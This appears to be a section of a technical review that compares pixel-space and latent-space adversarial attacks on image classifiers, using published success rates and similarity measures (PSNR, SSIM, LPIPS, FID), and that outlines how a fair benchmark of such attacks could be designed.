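Shukla and Banerjee quote the best of three results for each dataset, and both quoted figures come from the least accurate classifier. The closest match to their own discriminator is the MNIST ResNet-18, where the attack reached only 38.49%. Using that result would favour the GAN even more, but it would compare a result on an unseen network with one on a network trained with the attack.

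Yang and colleagues' tests of AdvGAN on the three MNIST classifiers give some idea of how much this difference can matter. AdvGAN succeeded on 98.21%, 98.58% and 61.06% of images when it attacked the classifier it had trained against. On classifiers it had not trained against, its success ranged from 8.85% to 70.58%. If Shukla and Banerjee's images transferred similarly to an independent classifier, their success rates would fall considerably, and the fall could be larger because their discriminator had also learned to respond to those images.

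*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, lists the method among latent-space attacks, but nobody appears to have tested it on an independent classifier in a replication or published reply.

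## Success rate against similarity: comparing the two kinds of attack

Papers on pixel attacks and latent attacks usually measure similarity differently and test different classifiers. On MNIST, simple arithmetic converts the older results to a common scale. For photographs, three recent papers test both kinds of attack side by side.

### MNIST results in decibels

Dividing an L2 distance by the square root of the number of pixel values gives the root-mean-square change, which can be converted to PSNR. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the divisor is 28. The Carlini-Wagner attack's average distance of 1.36 for the easiest target becomes a root-mean-square change of 0.049, or 26.3 dB. The GAN attack by Shukla and Banerjee was reported with PSNR scores, so its L2 distances are calculated from those.

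| Attack on MNIST | L2 at 28 × 28 | PSNR | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, easiest target | 1.36 | 26.3 dB | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner, random target | 1.76 | 24.0 dB | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner, hardest target | 2.60 | 20.6 dB | 100% |
| DeepFool, untargeted | 2.11 | 22.5 dB | 100% |
| GAN, untargeted | 2.30 | 21.7 dB | 90.8% |
| GAN, targeted | 3.91 | 17.1 dB | 92.9% |

The untargeted GAN learns one fixed wrong label for each class, so its closest match among the pixel results is Carlini-Wagner with a random target. The GAN's changes are about 30% larger than that attack's when the GAN is untargeted and 2.2 times as large when it is targeted.

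This ranking is only rough, because Shukla and Banerjee do not state the range of their pixel values. Their generator follows DCGAN, which normally uses values from −1 to 1. If they computed PSNR on these values with the formula for a range of 0 to 1, their scores are 6 dB too low. The correct scores would be 27.7 and 23.1 dB, and the untargeted GAN would score higher than every pixel result in the table. Their reported L2 change of 0.079, if it is a root-mean-square change, gives about 22 dB. That agrees with the untargeted score, but both figures would contain the same error.

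Averaging has a smaller effect in the other direction, making the converted figures for the pixel attacks somewhat too low, because the average PSNR of a set of images is at least as high as the PSNR calculated from their average distance. Shukla and Banerjee also enlarged the digits to 64 by 64 pixels, which hardly affects PSNR but smooths the strokes and may make them easier for an autoencoder to copy.

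The classifiers differ even more. The pixel attacks had to fool a fixed network, whereas the GAN's classifier learned to give generated images the wrong label. Čermák and Adam's decoder attack allows a cleaner comparison, since they ran it and Carlini-Wagner on the same MNIST networks. On the ordinary network, the decoder attack's longer distances correspond to a PSNR 4.5 dB lower than Carlini-Wagner's for targeted attacks and 5.8 dB lower for untargeted ones. Reconstruction error cannot explain the gap, because the decoder also generated the clean digits.

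On photographs, the PSNR gap is far larger when the attacker has the classifier's gradients. Carlini-Wagner's average distance of 0.32 on ImageNet, spread over 268,203 pixel values, is equivalent to a PSNR of 64 dB. Stable Diffusion's VAE reaches only about 26 dB when it encodes and decodes a photograph with no attack. An attack that outputs decoded images therefore cannot match the PSNR of a minimum-norm pixel attack. The case for latent attacks is stronger when the image has to fool a classifier the attacker cannot access.

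### Latent Transfer Attack against pixel attacks

*Latent Transfer Attack*, from March 2026, tests this case. The method encodes a photograph with Stable Diffusion's VAE, then adjusts the code for 150 steps to raise a surrogate classifier's cross-entropy. At each step it averages the loss over four randomly resized and cropped copies of the decoded image, so the result does not depend on exact pixel alignment. The soft pixel budget is 16/255. Every tenth step, a slight blur smooths the change to the code.

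The paper compares the method with six pixel attacks designed to transfer to other classifiers, most of which disturb the surrogate's internal features. The comparison also includes DiffAttack, which partly reverses a diffusion model's denoising process and changes the resulting noisy code. The test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and nine classifiers: five convolutional networks and four transformers. The table gives the results with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The success rates are averages over all nine classifiers, including the surrogate.

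| Attack | Success | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (encode and decode only) | 10.2% | 26.0 dB | 0.84 | 0.118 | 35 |
| GI-FGSM (pixels) | 52.2% | 25.9 dB | 0.72 | 0.323 | 96 |
| MFAA (pixels) | 67.0% | 27.0 dB | 0.76 | 0.270 | 106 |
| ANDA (pixels) | 74.1% | 27.0 dB | 0.76 | 0.285 | 100 |
| ILPD (pixels) | 74.4% | 25.0 dB | 0.69 | 0.302 | 115 |
| BFA (pixels) | 82.7% | 26.9 dB | 0.76 | 0.271 | 111 |
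| P2FA (pixels) | 83.4% | 26.9 dB | 0.76 | 0.232 | 121 |
| DiffAttack (latent) | 51.1% | 23.3 dB | 0.76 | 0.124 | 49 |
| Latent Transfer Attack | 89.9% | 22.3 dB | 0.74 | 0.235 | 97 |

Latent Transfer Attack has the highest success rate and the lowest PSNR. Its advantage over P2FA comes entirely from the transformers, where it succeeded on 86.5% of images and P2FA on 68.1%. On the four convolutional networks other than the surrogate, P2FA had the higher success rate, 94.5% compared with 90.9%.

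The method also had a higher success rate than the other attacks against defences that clean up an image before classifying it, averaging 70.8% over five defences, compared with 47.9% for the next best attack. Its changes are mostly broad and smooth, so a filter that removes fine noise leaves much of them in place.

The pixel budget ε hardly limits this attack. The success rate stayed between 89.5% and 89.9% as ε varied from 4/255 to 32/255. A strict limit of 16/255 would guarantee a PSNR of at least 24.0 dB, so an average of 22.3 dB means that many images exceed the limit. Reconstruction alone changes pixels by a root mean square of about 13 levels out of 255, which is most of the budget, before the attack starts.

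The blur and the number of steps instead control the trade-off between success rate and similarity. More steps raised the success rate but worsened LPIPS and FID. A stronger blur improved both scores but lowered the success rate from 97.8% to 82.3%. Without blur, penalty or random resizing, the attack succeeded on 96.8% of images, at 19.9 dB and an LPIPS of 0.369.

The results also depend on the surrogate. With VGG-16, the method succeeded on 98.4% of images, compared with 79.3% for the best pixel attack. But its PSNR fell to 18.8 dB, and its SSIM and LPIPS were also worse than that pixel attack's.

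### Why PSNR and LPIPS disagree

DiffAttack has a lower PSNR than all six pixel attacks but by far the best LPIPS. The two measures penalise different kinds of change. Suppose a row of 100 pixels is black on the left and white on the right, and an attack moves the edge by one pixel. One value changes by 1, so the mean squared error is 0.01 and the PSNR is 20 dB. Noise that changes every value by 0.05 gives a higher PSNR, 26 dB, although a viewer is more likely to notice grain on a smooth surface than a slightly displaced edge.

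A decoder tends to redraw fine texture and shift edges slightly. PSNR counts these changes in full, but LPIPS is less sensitive to a slight edge shift than to new grain. Latent attacks also have a built-in advantage on LPIPS because Stable Diffusion's VAE is trained to minimise the same kind of perceptual loss.

If the reconstruction error and the attack's changes are uncorrelated, their mean squared errors add up, so subtracting the reconstruction error shows how much of the low PSNR the attack itself causes. For Latent Transfer Attack, the total is 0.0059 and reconstruction contributes 0.0025. The remaining 0.0034 corresponds to a PSNR of 24.7 dB, which is still lower than that of any of the six pixel attacks. If DiffAttack has the same reconstruction error, the subtraction would raise its PSNR to about 26.7 dB, level with the better pixel attacks.

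Images with a better LPIPS were not always harder for people to spot. In a small study for the same paper, eight people saw single images and judged whether each was original or modified. They judged 91.5% of the clean photographs to be original, compared with 57.0% of DiffAttack's images, 19.2% of GI-FGSM's, 19.0% of Latent Transfer Attack's and 11.5% of P2FA's. Latent Transfer Attack fooled far more classifiers than GI-FGSM, but its images were about as easy to spot despite their much better LPIPS.

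### A diffusion attack that uses the victim's scores

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a latent attack that needs no surrogate. The attacker can see the victim's class probabilities but not its gradients. The method encodes a photograph as a latent code with Stable Diffusion, adds noise by reversing the last five of 20 denoising steps, and then removes the noise. Before the first denoising step and after each one, it tries small random changes to the code and has the victim classify the decoded images. It uses the results to estimate which direction raises the probability of the strongest wrong class, and moves the code that way.

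Each of the six updates may change any number in the code by at most 0.1, so the total change to a number can be more than 0.1.

The next table gives averages over 11 ImageNet classifiers. ZOsignSGD is the most effective of six ways of estimating the direction. ACA, DiffAttack and the two versions of APA are latent attacks that rely on transfer.

| Attack | Accuracy left | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
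|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original photographs) | 89.4% | – | – | – | 57.8 |
| DiffAttack | 39.4% | 22.5 dB | 0.66 | 0.143 | 65.4 |
| ACA | 38.6% | 18.0 dB | 0.57 | 0.386 | 64.8 |
| APA-SG | 28.0% | 19.5 dB | 0.65 | 0.250 | 65.2 |
| APA-GC | 17.7% | 21.1 dB | 0.67 | 0.220 | 72.0 |
| ZOsignSGD, 360 queries | 21.3% | 23.3 dB | 0.68 | 0.108 | 59.4 |
| ZOsignSGD, 720 queries | 12.1% | 23.3 dB | 0.69 | 0.107 | 59.6 |
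| ZOsignSGD, 720 queries, guided | 6.1% | 21.6 dB | 0.64 | 0.164 | 67.4 |

With 720 queries, the new attack beats all four transfer attacks in every column. However, it can query each victim model hundreds of times per image, while the transfer attacks have no access to the victim, so the comparison reflects the value of that access as much as that of the method. Two pixel attacks in the same test had FIDs of 77.2 and 94.0, but the paper gives no PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS for them.

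The guided version also steers the denoising process towards the strongest wrong class. This halves the remaining accuracy, but it adds features of that class to the picture and worsens all four image scores.

### Why a nearly flat FID is not a free attack

Chen, Cheng and colleagues also varied the latent limit. Raising it from 0.02 to 0.1 cut the average accuracy of two classifiers from 78.9% to 22.4%, while FID rose only from 57.7 to 59.9. Unaltered photographs already score 57.8, so most of the FID comes from the difference between the test photographs and the reference set, not from the attack. The small rise is therefore weak evidence that the higher limit barely changed the images.

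When FID is already high before an attack, it may not show how much the attack changes the photographs. Part of FID is the squared distance between the average features of two sets. If the whole 57.8 came from this part, the photographs' average would lie 7.6 from the reference average. An attack that shifted the photographs' average by 1.45 at right angles to the line between the two averages would add only 2.1, raising the score to 59.9. A shift of the same size towards the reference would lower the score to about 38, as if the attack had improved the pictures. Changes that cancel out across the set do not affect the average.

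PSNR and LPIPS, which compare each image with its original, show that greater success came with less similarity. The weakest of the six search methods left accuracy at 79.6% with 360 queries, and its images had a PSNR of 24.5 dB and an LPIPS of 0.077. ZOsignSGD lowered accuracy to 21.3%, with a PSNR of 23.3 dB and an LPIPS of 0.108, which is 40% higher. This loss of similarity is moderate given how much more often the attack succeeded, but FID captures little of it. Since even the weakest attack had a PSNR of 24.5 dB, much of the distance in every row is probably reconstruction error.

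FID also depends heavily on the test setup. DiffAttack's FID is 49 in *Latent Transfer Attack*, 65 here and 41 in the DAASH paper discussed below, and its SSIM is 0.76, 0.66 and 0.89, respectively. The surrogates, image sizes and reference sets differ, so scores from different papers should not be ranked together.

Measures that don't compare an adversarial image with its original can make an attack look even better. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025), which introduced APA, reports a higher aesthetic score for its adversarial images than for the clean ones. This may mean that Stable Diffusion produces attractive images, but the score doesn't measure whether they still match the photographs.

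### DAASH: pixel attacks under a perceptual loss

Pixel attacks can also aim for perceptual similarity. Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DAASH*, combine existing pixel attacks instead of designing a new one. At each stage, their method runs several attacks on the same image, takes a weighted average of the results and passes it to the next stage. It learns the weights by minimising

$$\lambda_1\, p_y(x') + \lambda_2\,\big(1 - \text{SSIM}(x, x')\big),$$

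where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. Most of the component attacks have a budget of 7/255, but Carlini-Wagner has none, so a combination that includes it has no fixed budget either.

The table shows the results on an ImageNet classifier trained to resist attacks, for 1,000 images that it had classified correctly. The second column gives the success rate after a purifier, a network trained to remove adversarial noise, has processed the images. AdvAD is another diffusion attack.

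| Attack | Success | After purifier | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 98.5% | 63.7% | 0.98 | 0.026 | 7 |
| DAASH | 98.8% | 96.6% | 0.97 | 0.043 | 19 |
| AutoAttack | 94.9% | 72.6% | 0.93 | 0.076 | 22 |
| DiffAttack | 92.5% | 89.8% | 0.89 | 0.076 | 41 |
| AdvAD | 89.2% | 86.8% | 0.71 | 0.195 | 50 |

Without the purifier, plain Carlini-Wagner beats both diffusion attacks on success rate and on all three image scores. This result limits what can be concluded from the latent attacks' good LPIPS scores in the transfer tests, because the pixel attacks in those tests were designed to use all of a large budget, whereas Carlini-Wagner stops as soon as it reaches the decision boundary.

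The purifier reverses part of this ranking, because it easily pushes an image that lies almost on the boundary back across it. DAASH keeps nearly all its success, but with a higher LPIPS. *DASH*, the later version of the paper, explains that the method keeps optimizing for more confident errors after Carlini-Wagner's gradient has vanished, and that the extra distortion slightly lowers similarity. The paper tests Carlini-Wagner only with κ = 0. A larger κ might have closed much of the gap, which could be checked by running Carlini-Wagner at several values of κ.

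On CIFAR-100, Carlini-Wagner and DASH images made with one robust classifier as the surrogate had the same SSIM, 0.944. When transferred to three other robust classifiers, DASH's images fooled them 80% of the time and Carlini-Wagner's 53%. AdvAD's images fooled them 70% of the time, at a lower SSIM of 0.83. With another surrogate, AdvAD and DASH both succeeded about 63% of the time.

DASH optimises SSIM, so its SSIM scores are not independent evidence of quality. Its LPIPS scores are more convincing. When the researchers replaced SSIM with LPIPS in the loss, SSIM fell from 0.944 to 0.923, as expected, but LPIPS also got slightly worse, from 0.0139 to 0.0155. The replacement may have changed how the loss weights success against similarity, since the average success rate rose slightly.

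### What a chosen target costs

Targeting a specific class increases the distance a minimum-norm pixel attack must move the image, but doesn't lower its success rate. In its original tests, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded every time, whatever the target. The table converts its distances into the loss of PSNR relative to the easiest target.

| Dataset | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|
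| MNIST | 2.2 dB | 5.6 dB |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.8 dB | 9.5 dB |
| ImageNet | 9.5 dB | 16.8 dB |

Attacking the hardest target instead of the easiest causes the largest relative loss of similarity on ImageNet, where the easiest target is the best of 100. Attacks on the hardest targets there still reach a PSNR of 47 dB, so the loss is invisible in practice. On MNIST, the same attack reaches only 20.6 dB, and people can often see the change.

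On MNIST, the targeted version of the GAN attack scored 4.6 dB lower than the untargeted version, and its SSIM was also lower. The attack's success rates changed little, but they do not measure how hard targeting is, because the classifier learned the target label together with the generator.

Čermák and Adam's results are more informative. Targeting lengthened the distance for both attacks, but by a factor about 14% smaller for their decoder attack than for Carlini-Wagner. A decoder can change the shape of a digit, which may help more when the attack has to reach a particular class. Still, Carlini-Wagner, the pixel attack, had the shorter distance both with and without a target class.

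*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* also sets a much lower SSIM threshold for targeted success than for untargeted success, which reflects the greater loss of similarity in targeted attacks.

Targeted attacks carry an additional risk in latent space, because a generator can reach the target class by drawing an object of that class. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, transfer became common only when the background contained such an object. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues chose targeted attacks for their main test because these are harder, and separately checked whether the images still showed the original subject. The comparisons in *Latent Transfer Attack*, the score-based diffusion paper and *DAASH* are all untargeted, so they don't show which kind of attack targeting hinders more on modern classifiers.

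### Designing a fair test

A fair comparison would give every attack the same access to one fixed classifier, trained without any of the attacks, and test them all on the same images, which the classifier labels correctly. In the main test of *DAASH*, every attack has full access to the same classifiers and uses images that they label correctly. However, developers usually train robust classifiers like these on examples from projected gradient descent, one of the attacks that the method can combine. The score-based diffusion paper uses the same images and classifiers for all its attacks, but gives only its own methods access to the classifiers' scores.

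Every test of a latent attack needs a control that encodes and decodes the images without attacking them, to measure the errors and the loss of similarity that reconstruction causes. *Latent Transfer Attack* includes this control. A test should report similarity both with and without subtracting the loss from reconstruction.

Plotting each attack as a single point can also mislead. Suppose attack A fools the classifier on all of four images, at LPIPS distances of 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.40, and attack B fools it on three, each at 0.15. A has the higher success rate, and B has the better average similarity. If only images with an LPIPS of at most 0.12 count, A succeeds on 50% and B on none. At a limit of 0.20, A succeeds on 50% and B on 75%, and at 0.50, A succeeds on 100% and B on 75%. A curve of success rate against the LPIPS limit shows these changes. AttackBench draws such curves for pixel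 norms, and the same method would work with a perceptual distance.

For each attack, the tester should vary whatever sets its strength, such as κ, the number of steps or the latent limit, and keep the successful image most similar to the original. The tester can save every image with 8-bit pixel values and then measure the wrong class's lead in logits, rather than report only κ, which many latent attacks lack.

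Latent-HSJA is a latent attack that uses only the victim's labels. Chen, Cheng and colleagues ran it on a ResNet-50 and found that many of its images returned to the right class when saved. Raising the number of queries from 360 to 7,200 brought the images closer to the originals and improved FID from 67.5 to 60.9. But because the attack had no confidence margin, it also became weaker, and the classifier's accuracy rose from 37.9% to 45.2%.

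The similarity score should come from a measure that no attack optimises, and people should check both whether the true label still applies and whether the images look modified. Fazlija and colleagues provide a procedure for the second check, which they estimate takes 18 minutes per participant. Paying their 346 participants at their example rate of £9 an hour would cost about £930, before the recruitment platform's fees. They also found that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, consistently flagged the images from four of their six attacks, so a model can screen out obvious failures before people see them.

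*Latent Transfer Attack* comes closest to this design overall. It tests both families on the same photographs and classifiers, measures the reconstruction error, varies the strength of its own attack and asks people about the results. However, it runs each competing attack at only one setting and does not report the lead in logits. Its human study had only eight participants, who did not label what the images showed.
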